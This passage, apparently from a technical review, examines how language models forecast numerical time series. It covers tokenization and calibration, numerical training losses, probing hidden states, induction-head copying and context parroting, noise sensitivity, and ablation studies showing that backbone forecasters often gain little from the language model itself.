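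### Why GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3

GPT-4's CRPS on the Darts series was significantly worse than GPT-3's, although GPT-4 was much stronger on language tasks. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to tokenization. Spaces between digits did not work well with GPT-4's tokenizer, so they gave the model unspaced numbers, which the tokenizer splits into groups of up to three digits.

Their other explanation is a loss of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, outcomes fall inside its 80% intervals about 80% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer and was already known to harm calibration on question answering. Unlike cross-entropy, this reward does not train the model to keep its probabilities accurate.

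The comparison cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of chat training. The team also used different sampling settings for the two models, and it could not tune GPT-4's settings to each series because OpenAI's interface gave no likelihoods. Llama 2 provides a cleaner test because its chat and base versions share a tokenizer. The chat versions still tended to forecast markedly worse than the base versions, so chat training can worsen forecasts on its own.

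GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3 mainly in the spread of its forecasts. It continued noise-free artificial series considerably better than GPT-3 did. On the real series, its predictions were only slightly worse, but its forecast intervals were much less reliable.

### What cross-entropy leaves out

Cross-entropy does not encode that 499 is close to 500, whereas losses designed for numbers rank errors by size. Squared error is $(y-\hat y)^2$. The quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, for a forecast $q$ of the $\tau$-quantile is

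$$\max\big(\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\big).$$

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss for a forecast that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. The measures compare as follows for a true value of 500.

| Forecast | Squared error | Quantile loss, τ = 0.9 | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |
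| 510 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 900 | 160,000 | 40 | 1 |

Counting wrong digits exaggerates the problem, because during training the model predicts each digit from the true earlier digits. Suppose it splits its probability evenly between 499 and 500, and the answer is 500. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ on the first digit and almost nothing on the other two, because the model assigns nearly all its probability to zeros after a 5. The loss would be the same if the other half of the probability were on 900 instead of 499, even though 900 is much further from the answer.

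A program can introduce a further error when it turns the distribution into a single number. The mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and the most probable value maximises the chance of being exactly right. Suppose demand is 0 with probability 0.51 and 100 with probability 0.49. The most probable value is 0 but the mean is 49, so a program that takes the most probable value does badly on squared error even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*.

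They also proved that the mean can still be far off when the probabilities are only slightly wrong. Shifting 1% of the probability from 500 to 501 raises the mean by 0.01, whereas shifting it to 5,000 raises the mean by 45. Cross-entropy penalises both shifts equally if neither 501 nor 5,000 ever occurs.

### Training on numerical error

Lukasik and colleagues' remedy, RAFT, fine-tunes the model on the squared error of its mean prediction:

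$$\Big(y-\sum_{v}p(v)\,v\Big)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over a small grid of candidate values. One of their tests was to predict the number of stars, from one to five, that a customer gave in an Amazon review of a wireless product. The table gives the root-mean-square error for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, most probable answer | 0.88 | 0.89 |
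| Cross-entropy, most probable answer | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Cross-entropy, mean | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Separate numerical output layer | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| RAFT | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The large improvement comes from training on squared error, which the last two methods both do. RAFT's small lead over a separate output layer depends on pretraining. When the smaller model started from random weights, RAFT's error was 1.85 and the output layer's was 0.94.

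In the version of Number Token Loss that Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, recommend, the loss for a number token with true value $y$ is

$$-\log p(y)+\lambda\sum_v p(v)\,|y-v|,\qquad \lambda=0.3.$$

Suppose the true digit is 5 and the model gives it probability 0.6. Cross-entropy is 0.51 however the model splits the remaining 0.4 among the other digits. The full loss is 0.63 if the model puts all of the remainder on the digit 4, and 0.99 if it puts it all on 9.

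On arithmetic and other mathematical questions, adding the distance penalty raised the accuracy of a T5 model with 220 million parameters from 64% to 75%. On questions harder than those in training, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.2%. A three-billion-parameter T5 improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When a small T5 model predicted how funny people found a joke, the penalty reduced the error from 2.01 to 1.81, which is about the error obtained with a separate numerical output layer. Most of that gain required one token per digit, since with T5's original tokenizer the penalty reduced the error only to 1.97.

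These tests involve mathematics and ratings, not time series. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, is somewhat closer to forecasting. Fine-tuning with Number Token Loss also gave better predictions of numbers and probabilities there than ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty gives every digit position the same weight, as Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge. Digit by digit, 499 is 19 away from 500 (1 + 9 + 9), while 900 is only 4 away. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* scores the whole number instead. A model already trained with cross-entropy writes complete numbers, and reinforcement learning rewards those with a small squared error. For a target of 100, an answer of 101 then earns a much larger reward than an answer of 200, although each has one wrong digit. The paper reports consistent gains over token-level losses on tabular data and on predicting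 properties of computer code.

### Digits without a special loss

Song and Bahri's experiments suggest that cross-entropy is a smaller obstacle than this work implies. They attached a small network that writes digits to an ordinary numerical network and trained both from scratch with cross-entropy alone. On most real-world prediction tasks, the combined network ranked outcomes better than the same numerical network with a standard numerical output. On artificial functions, the two versions had similar rank correlations, at 89.6 and 89.1 for five variables and 86.1 and 86.8 for twenty, on a scale up to 100.

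Rank correlation ignores the size of errors, so these scores favour cross-entropy more than the squared errors reported by Lukasik and colleagues do. However, the digit-writing network also did well on density estimation, where magnitudes matter. On bike-rental data, its average negative log-likelihood was 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the number format, against 4.59 for a network that outputs a mixture of bell curves. The mixture network did better on some other datasets, including one on aerofoil noise, where it scored 0.12 against 0.34 to 0.40.

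Song and Bahri used one token per digit and allowed only valid numbers. They say ordinary language models meet these conditions only approximately. Under these conditions, a network can learn from examples which numbers are close to each other, which supports the view that cross-entropy mainly increases the amount of numerical data a model needs.

### Accuracy and calibration can conflict

A loss that improves the point forecast can distort the distribution around it. RAFT's loss depends only on the mean, so a model that splits its probability between 0 and 8 scores as well as one that puts it all on 4. A reward for the squared error of each sampled number does constrain the spread, but in the wrong way. For a fixed outcome $y$ and a sampled forecast $\hat y$,

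$$\mathbb{E}(\hat y-y)^2=(\mathbb{E}\hat y-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y).$$

The model can always improve its reward by making its samples less varied, even when the outcome is very uncertain. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* itself notes that reinforcement learning may sharpen the output distribution.

Number Token Loss has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a digit is 5 in 80% of cases and 9 in the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives 9 its true probability of 0.2. Adding the distance penalty at its usual weight lowers that optimal probability to about 0.12, so the model would understate the chance of a high value.

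*DEL* also criticises Number Token Loss for making digit distributions too sharp. Its own loss does not use numerical distance and outperformed the distance-based losses on seven mathematical benchmarks. But each problem in those benchmarks has a single right answer, so they do not test whether a model represents uncertainty well. Quantile losses at several levels suit forecasting better, because they reward accurate estimates of the spread as well as the centre.

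### Errors over long outputs

In LLMTime, each value the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model's own errors can accumulate and make the forecast worse. If it overestimates every increase by 0.1, its forecast is 9.6 too high after 96 steps. Forecast intervals should still widen somewhat over the horizon when the future becomes less certain, as it does for a random walk. LLMTime's intervals widened in this way on a series of airline passenger numbers.

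Longer outputs are also more likely to contain a bad token. A forecast of 96 three-digit values with commas takes 384 tokens. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, about 32% of continuations would contain such an error. GPT-4 sometimes stopped producing readable numbers before it completed the forecast, even on artificial series.

A wrong leading digit or an extra digit causes a much larger error than a wrong final digit. Song and Bahri saw this in number formats with an exponent, where one wrong token can multiply the value many times over. Averaging more samples increased the error, because an extreme value became more likely to appear. Training the network to write each number several times and taking a majority vote at each digit position reduced the error substantially, although too many repetitions made the task harder to learn. LLMTime has good reason to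 use a median, which is much less sensitive than a mean to a few extreme samples.

### Reading a forecast before the model writes it

Sampling is slow because each digit of each sample takes another run of the model. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to read the distribution for the next value from the hidden states instead. They gave Llama 2 7B a series ending in a comma and collected the hidden states at that comma from the last eight layers. One part of their probe predicts the order of magnitude of the next number, and another predicts its value relative to that magnitude. They trained the probe on the model's own output distribution, which they estimated from 100 samples per series.

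The probe identified the order of magnitude in more than 90% of cases. Llama 2 writes numbers digit by digit, so a number's length is fixed only when the model writes the comma or decimal point after the leading digits. But the hidden states contain good evidence of that length before the first digit. On artificial series with values between −1 and 1, the team also compared forecasts with the true next value.

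| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, mean of samples | 0.0555 |
| Probe trained to predict that mean | 0.0562 |
| Llama 2, most probable token at each step | 0.0668 |
| Gaussian process, a standard statistical method | 0.0717 |
| Average of the series | 0.0878 |
| Last value | 0.1226 |

The probe was about as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 samples. A second probe, trained with the quantile loss, predicted intervals. On artificial data, its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real series, they contained 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% on datasets absent from its training data, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

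These percentages count Llama 2's own samples rather than actual outcomes, so they do not show that its forecasts are well calibrated. If the model is overconfident, its intervals will be too narrow, and a probe that reproduces them will still score perfectly. The probe is also a small neural network, so it may compute part of the forecast itself from the history contained in the hidden states. The experiments forecast only one step ahead, so they do not test how errors accumulate.

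When Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, probes did far better than the written answers. In these forecasting results, the probe is no more accurate than the average of the model's samples, so there is no sign that the model encodes a better forecast than its samples provide. A single written answer, however, omits the spread of the samples and their mean, which is more accurate than the most probable string.

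In the LLMTime experiments, Gruver and colleagues fitted formulas of increasing complexity to a noisy series made from a straight line plus a cosine, then measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each formula's continuation. GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced fit and simplicity, yet its sampled forecasts of such series were poor. They suggest that a good continuation can be more probable than any other single string and still be rare among samples, because the many slightly worse strings together account for most of the probability.

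GPT-4 found it harder to name the function behind a series than to continue the series. It could continue the noise-free series, but when asked which of eleven functions had produced a given series, it never identified three of them. Its written reasoning contained plain mistakes, such as describing an S-shaped curve as having one peak and one valley. At least some of the failures therefore arose when the model compared the series with the candidate functions in words, a step that continuing the digits does not require.

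## Copying earlier patterns, and what noise does to it

GPT-4 could continue some clean series without being able to name the function that generated them. A model can do this by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and repeating what came after it. This copying needs no formula, and it works on sequences that were not in the training data, as long as they repeat.

### Patterns in arbitrary symbols

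Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tested how much pattern completion depends on familiar symbols. In one example, the prompt pairs 530 with 35, 761 with 67 and 923 with 29, and then gives 485. The rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third, so the right continuation is 84. For a harder test, they used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver must work out how one grid turns into another. They wrote the grids as digits, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, solved 85 of 800 problems.

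They then replaced each digit with a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so that 8 might become "falls" and 6 might become "+#". The model still solved 44 problems on average. On new puzzles that a program built from operations such as reverse, swap and repeat, random symbols lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%. Memorized answers can't explain much of this performance, so the model picked up most of the patterns from the prompt. The drop suggests that it also relied on what it had learned about digits.

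Forecasting often requires knowing how numbers are ordered, because a trend has no meaning in symbols without an order. When Mirchandani and colleagues wrote sine waves as integers from 0 to 100, several models continued them almost perfectly. Larger models and longer prompts gave better continuations. The models could also extend waves of growing amplitude, which copying alone cannot do because the correct values lie outside the range of the prompt.

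### Induction heads

The attention term in each layer sums the contributions of several attention heads, each with its own weighting of earlier positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that together copy earlier patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the pair raises the probability that B comes next.

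When a model reads the sequence 7 3 9 1 7, a head in an early layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of the 3 also encodes "preceded by 7". At the final 7, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to attend mostly to the 3 and makes 3 more likely as the next token. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

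Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version, in which A and B only need to resemble the earlier tokens, and suggest that it accounts for most in-context learning. Their evidence is strongest for small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of a longer context. For large models they had mainly correlations. For example, induction heads form during the same short phase of training in which in-context learning improves sharply.

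Researchers later removed attention heads from larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial token sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. A three-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing more than three induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B effectively disabled its detection of letter patterns. Other heads also contribute to in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's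 examples demonstrate.

None of these experiments used time series. In a series written as digits, a comma follows every number, so matching only the latest token would be useless. A model has to match several tokens at once, which probably takes several heads working together.

### Context parroting

In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) turned copying into a forecasting method that needs no training. For a series of $L$ values and a match length $D$, the method works as follows.

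1. Take the last $D$ values as the query.
2. Compute the Euclidean distance between the query and every earlier run of $D$ values that does not overlap it.
3. Find the closest run and copy everything that came after it, up to the end of the series.
4. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied values.

With $D=2$ and the series 10, 20, 15, 10, 20, the query is (10, 20). The earlier run (10, 20) is at distance 0, and (20, 15) is at distance 11.2. The algorithm therefore copies 15, 10, 20 and repeats it, which is correct as long as the pattern lasts.

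Copying fails on the series 10, 20, 12, 22, 14, 24 because the series has an upward trend. The query is (14, 24), and the closest earlier run is (12, 22), at distance 2.8. The values after that run are 14 and 24, so copying forecasts 14 and 24 again, whereas continuing the trend would give 16 and 26.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 16 | 26 | 18 | 28 | 20 | 30 |
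| Context parroting | 14 | 24 | 14 | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| Error | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

These are exactly the seasonal naive forecasts, although the algorithm was not given the period. The algorithm can never forecast a value above 24. Copying the changes between values (−8, +10) instead of the values would solve this example, but the published algorithm assumes the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Zhang and Gilpin leave a version for changing series to future work.

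One study compared parroting, which forecasts by copying earlier patterns in the series, with six time-series foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a good forecast soon diverges from the true values. Each forecaster received 512 past values and predicted the next 300. Parroting had the lowest average error and best reproduced the long-run distribution of values. It needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, a foundation model that uses a language model's architecture on numbers rounded into bins.

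Zhang and Gilpin ran the same comparison on simulated turbulence, heart recordings, measurements from electronic circuits, and simulated coupled oscillators. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps.

| Forecaster | Turbulence | Heart recordings | Circuits | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 0.403 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Chronos | 0.431 | 0.873 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
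| Chronos-Bolt | 0.567 | 0.752 | 0.349 | 0.961 |
| TimesFM | 0.510 | 0.723 | 0.196 | 0.624 |
| Time-MoE | 0.394 | 0.799 | 0.206 | 0.070 |
| Moirai | 0.382 | 0.684 | 0.213 | 0.004 |
| DynaMix | 0.505 | 0.777 | 0.425 | 0.076 |

The differences on turbulence and heart recordings are small compared with the variation between series. Several of the foundation models failed because their forecasts drifted towards the mean, which flattened the oscillations. Chronos copies more than the others, and it was the most accurate transformer on the chaotic systems. With short contexts it was more accurate than parroting, probably because it can also continue a local trend.

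Copying can also mislead Chronos. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a sine wave that first grows and then shrinks. Chronos matched the latest, shrinking waves to similar ones near the start and predicted growth. Chronos-Bolt, a variant that represents stretches of the series as continuous vectors, relied more on recent values and did much better. When the series had no growing part, there was no misleading pattern to copy, and both models continued the decline to some extent.

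All of these forecasters learned from time series, not text. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that text-trained models forecast in a similar way, by reusing induction heads that formed during training on language. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a text-trained model.

### Transition rules learned from the prompt

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, make a stronger claim for text-trained models. They gave Llama 2 13B about a thousand values from a simulated system, without describing it, and read off the model's probability distribution for the next value. Because they had chosen the system's rule, they could compare this distribution with the true one.

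One of the systems was a Markov chain with four states, in which the next state depends only on the current one, through a table of probabilities that they drew at random. Another was the noisy logistic map, a chaotic system with the rule

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t+\epsilon_t),\qquad f(x)=3.9\,x(1-x),$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is a small random disturbance. For small disturbances, the next value approximately follows a bell curve with mean $f(x_t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma|f'(x_t)|$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\epsilon_t$. A good forecaster must therefore be more certain at some values than at others. Llama 2 learned both the mean and the changing spread.

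In most systems, the gap between the model's distribution and the true one shrank roughly as a power of the context length, a pattern Liu and colleagues call an in-context scaling law. Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, clearly deviated from this law. They attribute the deviation to Brownian motion's lack of a stable long-run distribution. There are far more possible number strings of this length than tokens in the training data, so memorization is very unlikely.

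A forecaster can match a transition rule without having a formula for it. If state 3 followed 30 of the 40 past occurrences of state 2, counting gives a probability of 0.75 that it will follow the next one. Liu and colleagues used such a counting model as a baseline, and its error curve resembled Llama's. Small neural networks fitted to the logistic map produced similar curves.

Zhang and Gilpin showed that parroting follows a power law too. A longer context contains more past states, so the best match is closer to the current state, and the one-step error falls in proportion to the distance. If the system's states fill a region of dimension $d$, the expected distance to the nearest of $L$ past states shrinks as

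$$\text{error}\propto L^{-1/d}.$$

Halving the error takes a context four times as long when $d=2$ and eight times as long when $d=3$. For chaotic systems $d$ is usually not a whole number, and across systems the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with $1/d$. A power law of this form is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the governing equation.

Their derivation covers deterministic and weakly random systems, not strongly random ones such as the Markov chains. There, copying a single earlier outcome also copies its noise. If each outcome has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a forecast copied from one perfect match has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, and the average of $k$ perfect matches has

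$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

To produce its accurate distributions, Llama 2 must therefore do something closer to counting or averaging over many earlier matches than to copying one, though that still isn't an explicit rule.

### Small noise, large errors

Noise more than doubles the error of actual language models. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the finding that LLMTime with GPT-4 continues clean mathematical functions almost perfectly. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1, the errors became much larger. Forecasts made from the exact function would have an average absolute error of only 0.0008 with this much noise in the outcomes.

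Parroting compares values by numerical distance, so noise of 0.001 would hardly change which match it chooses. Park and colleagues suspect that tokenization makes language models sensitive to such noise, since a tiny change in a value can change its digits and hide a pattern. They did not vary the encoding to test this. Induction heads that depend on nearly exact token matches would also be sensitive to noise, but no experiment here links them to the models' sensitivity.

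On eight real series from the Monash archive, the effect of added noise varied a lot between models. "Constant" noise shifts values by a fixed amount, and "missing" noise replaces them with a constant such as zero. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Forecaster | Original | Gaussian | Constant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
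| Llama 2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.744 |

Gaussian noise raised Llama 3 8B's error by 43% and GPT-4's by 5%, but did not raise Llama 2 7B's. On the original series, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B had slightly lower absolute errors than the linear models, but higher squared errors. With any of the three kinds of noise, both linear models beat every language model. Adding a sine wave as interference gave a similar result, with GPT-4o's error rising from 0.673 to 0.786 while DLinear-S's stayed at about 0.71.

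Park and colleagues fitted two linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, using only the input sequence as training data. They cut the sequence of 384 values into overlapping windows and fitted weights that predict the second half of each window from the first. Each weight depends on many windows, so most of the noise averages out.

The linear models also did better on standard benchmark data with no added noise. The table again gives mean absolute errors.

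| Forecaster | Electricity transformers | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with LLMTime | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o, history smoothed first | 0.200 | 0.372 | 0.170 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS, a neural forecaster | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

A linear model that needs little compute was usually better, but GPT-4o beat N-BEATS on all three datasets and ARIMA on two. Smoothing the history helped GPT-4o on two datasets but not on exchange rates, and other combinations of model and filter gave mixed results. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help on any of the three datasets at the same input length. Doubling the history to 768 values raised GPT-4o's error on the electricity data from 0.232 to 0.330, so the in-context scaling law seen in simulated systems evidently doesn't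 hold for every real series.

The comparison favours the linear models in one respect, because each learned from windows of all seven related series in the electricity data, whereas the language model received one series at a time. The linear models still did better in a further test that used a single variable per dataset and covered the whole test period. On the electricity data, RLinear-S had an error of 0.139, against 0.339 for GPT-4o. The most recent language models in these tests date from 2024, so newer ones may be less sensitive to noise.

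### Adding noise on purpose

Yin, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (December 2025) that adding noise improves forecasts. Their method, NLTS, adds a little random noise to the history before LLMTime writes it as digits, repeats this several times with different noise, and takes the median of the resulting forecasts. On Istanbul traffic, the mean absolute error fell from 0.330 to 0.181.

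This doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues, who added noise to clean functions and measured the harm. Yin and colleagues mostly used real series that were already noisy, and taking the median forecast from several altered prompts can cancel errors caused by one particular string of digits. The table gives the reduction in error relative to LLMTime on one electricity dataset, with the noise level as a fraction of the series' standard deviation.

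| Model | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.8% | −2.2% | 11.0% | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 63.0% | 13.7% | −4.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Changing the input by a thousandth of a standard deviation removed more than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error. If anything, this supports Park and colleagues' claim that language models are very sensitive to small changes in the input. The gains rise and fall without a clear pattern, so a user could not easily choose the noise level in advance. In their main results, Yin and colleagues report the best result across noise levels for each dataset, which makes the method look better than it would be in use.

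On artificial series that the models could not have memorized, the gains were smaller, with mean absolute error falling by about 7% to 17%. NLTS also beat ARIMA on these series. But Yin and colleagues don't cite Park and colleagues or include linear models fitted to a single input, so they don't answer the main objection.

They also offer a proof that noise reduces error, but their inequality uses the average of forecast minus target, not the size of that difference. By this measure, a forecast that is 10 too low is better than a perfect one.

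### A theorem about attention

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, looked for a mathematical reason why linear models do so well. They study autoregressive series, in which each value is a weighted sum of the last $p$ values plus independent noise:

$$x_t=\rho_1x_{t-1}+\rho_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\rho_px_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t.$$

The weights $\rho_j$ are fixed, and the series is stable, so it keeps returning to its mean. The theorem concerns a single layer of linear self-attention. Even with the best possible parameters, and for any finite history of $n$ values,

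$$\text{error}_{\text{attention}}\ \ge\ \text{error}_{\text{linear}}+\rho^\top\Delta_n\,\rho .$$

Both errors are expected squared errors one step ahead, and the linear predictor has the best fixed weights for the series. The last term is always positive, and for series with Gaussian noise it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. More layers can reduce the error, but never below the linear predictor's.

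The gap arises because the attention layer multiplies the latest values by weights that it computes from averages over the history. These averages vary from one history to the next, although the ideal weights are constant. As the history gets longer, the averages vary less and the gap closes.

Over long horizons, both the model's forecasts and the best possible forecasts collapse towards the mean. For $p=1$ and $\rho_1=0.8$, the best forecast has a squared error of 36% of the series' variance after one step and 89% after five. The theory predicts that attention's error reaches any given level no later than the best linear predictor's, and usually earlier.

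The proof makes strong assumptions. It leaves out the feed-forward networks in each layer and softmax, the function that lets an ordinary attention head put nearly all its weight on one close match, as copying requires. It also assumes that the input is a matrix of numbers arranged in windows of the right length, rather than a string of digit tokens. Zhou and colleagues say that softmax may make attention more expressive, and that they are not claiming transformers cannot fit time series.

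On an autoregressive series, no forecaster, including a full language model, can have a lower expected squared error than the best linear predictor, because that predictor's only error comes from unpredictable noise. The proof does not establish that a full language model must do strictly worse. It also doesn't fully explain Park and colleagues' results, since their linear models lost some accuracy by having to estimate their weights from one noisy history. On series with nonlinear rules, such as the logistic map, a linear predictor isn't optimal.

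## Removing the language model from language-model forecasters

Park and colleagues tested their linear models against language models that read and wrote digits. A backbone forecaster avoids digits by placing a pretrained language model between new layers trained on time series. Those layers could produce a good score on their own, so researchers can check whether the language model contributes anything by removing it and retraining the rest.

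### How a backbone forecaster works

*The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting* (Michaelsson and Nguyen, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a typical design. The system forecasts the next 48 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the previous 96.

1. Subtract the mean of the 96 values and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Cut the series into patches of 16 values, each starting 8 hours after the one before. With some padding at the end, this gives 12 patches.
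3. Convert each patch, through trained layers, into a vector of the size the language model uses for a token. The smaller of their two models uses 896 numbers.
4. Pass the 12 vectors through all 24 layers of the language model, whose weights stay frozen.
5. Join the 12 output vectors into one list of 10,752 numbers, and map the list to 48 forecasts with a trained linear layer.
6. Reverse step 1 to return to the original units.

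If $Z$ holds the patch vectors and $\mathrm{LM}$ stands for the language model's layers, step 5 is

$$\hat y=W\,\mathrm{flatten}(\mathrm{LM}(Z))+b .$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the layers that produce $Z$ to reduce the squared error of the forecast. Even with the language model frozen, the trained part here has about 155 million weights, whereas PatchTST, a patch-based transformer that the thesis trains from scratch for comparison, has 475,000 in total.

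Three well-known systems vary this design.

| System | Language model | How the series enters | What training changes inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | Patches, through a linear layer | Position embeddings and normalisation layers |
| Time-LLM | Llama | Patches, rewritten as mixtures of word embeddings, plus summary statistics | Nothing |
| CALF | GPT-2 | One vector per variable | Position embeddings and low-rank adapters |

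Time-LLM's input step, called reprogramming, first builds a small set of prototypes, each a trained mixture of the language model's word embeddings. Each patch $i$ then becomes a weighted sum over the prototypes $j$:

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\propto\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\big),$$

where $q_i$ comes from the patch, $k_j$ and $v_j$ come from the prototype, and $d$ is the length of $q_i$. The aim is to give the language model inputs that resemble words.

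CALF has two branches. One aligns the series with word embeddings and sends it through a frozen language model. The other uses a language model with low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small trained matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Extra loss terms penalize differences between the branches, and the branch with adapters produces the forecast.

*Time-LLM* (2023) reports that language models adapted by reprogramming can outperform specialised forecasters. The comparison tests the whole system, so it can't separate the language model's contribution from that of the trained layers.

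### Three ablations

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. They ran all three systems with the original code and settings, then changed only the language model. They deleted it in one ablation, replaced it with a single attention layer in another, and replaced it with a single transformer block in a third. The replacement layers started from random weights and were trained with the rest of the system.

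Removing the language model reduces the formula above to $\hat y=W\,\mathrm{flatten}(Z)+b$. OneFitsAll's input layer is also linear, so the remaining forecaster is a linear model of the past window, apart from the normalisation.

The test covered 13 datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, influenza, exchange rates and cash withdrawals. With two error measures per dataset, each system had 26 comparisons. At least one ablation did better than the full system in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

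These counts favour the ablations because they compare the language model with the best of three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, an ablation would come first in about 19.5 of 26 cases. Comparing each system only with the version without the language model gives a fairer count.

| System | Best of three ablations wins | Deletion alone wins | Deletion alone ties |
|---|---|---|---|
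| Time-LLM | 26 | 16 | 1 |
| CALF | 22 | 18 | 1 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 | 13 | 2 |

OneFitsAll was therefore about as accurate as its ablations. This is a poor result for the language model, which accounts for most of the system's size.

The finding that the ablations beat Time-LLM in every comparison also depends on how well Tan and colleagues reproduced Time-LLM. On the eight datasets in the original paper, their reproduction had a higher error than the published result on 15 of 16 measures. The published scores beat every ablation on 9 of those 16 measures and tied with the best ablation on 2.

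The difference in size and computing time is much clearer. On the weather data, Time-LLM had 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while its ablations averaged 245,000 parameters and 2.2 minutes. With the language model, forecasting took 28.2 times as long for Time-LLM, 2.3 times as long for OneFitsAll and 1.2 times as long for CALF.

### Random weights, shuffled inputs and less data

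Replacing a language model's pretrained weights with random ones removes what it learned from text but keeps its architecture, whereas deleting the model removes both. Tan and colleagues tested random weights in CALF on eight datasets with two error measures. When they trained the language model on the series, random starting weights beat pretrained ones in 9 of 16 cases, close to the 8 expected by chance.

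When the language model was not trained on the time series, pretrained weights did better than weights without text training in 14 of 16 cases, although never by much more than 3%. Text training apparently helped slightly, but training on the series made up for its absence.

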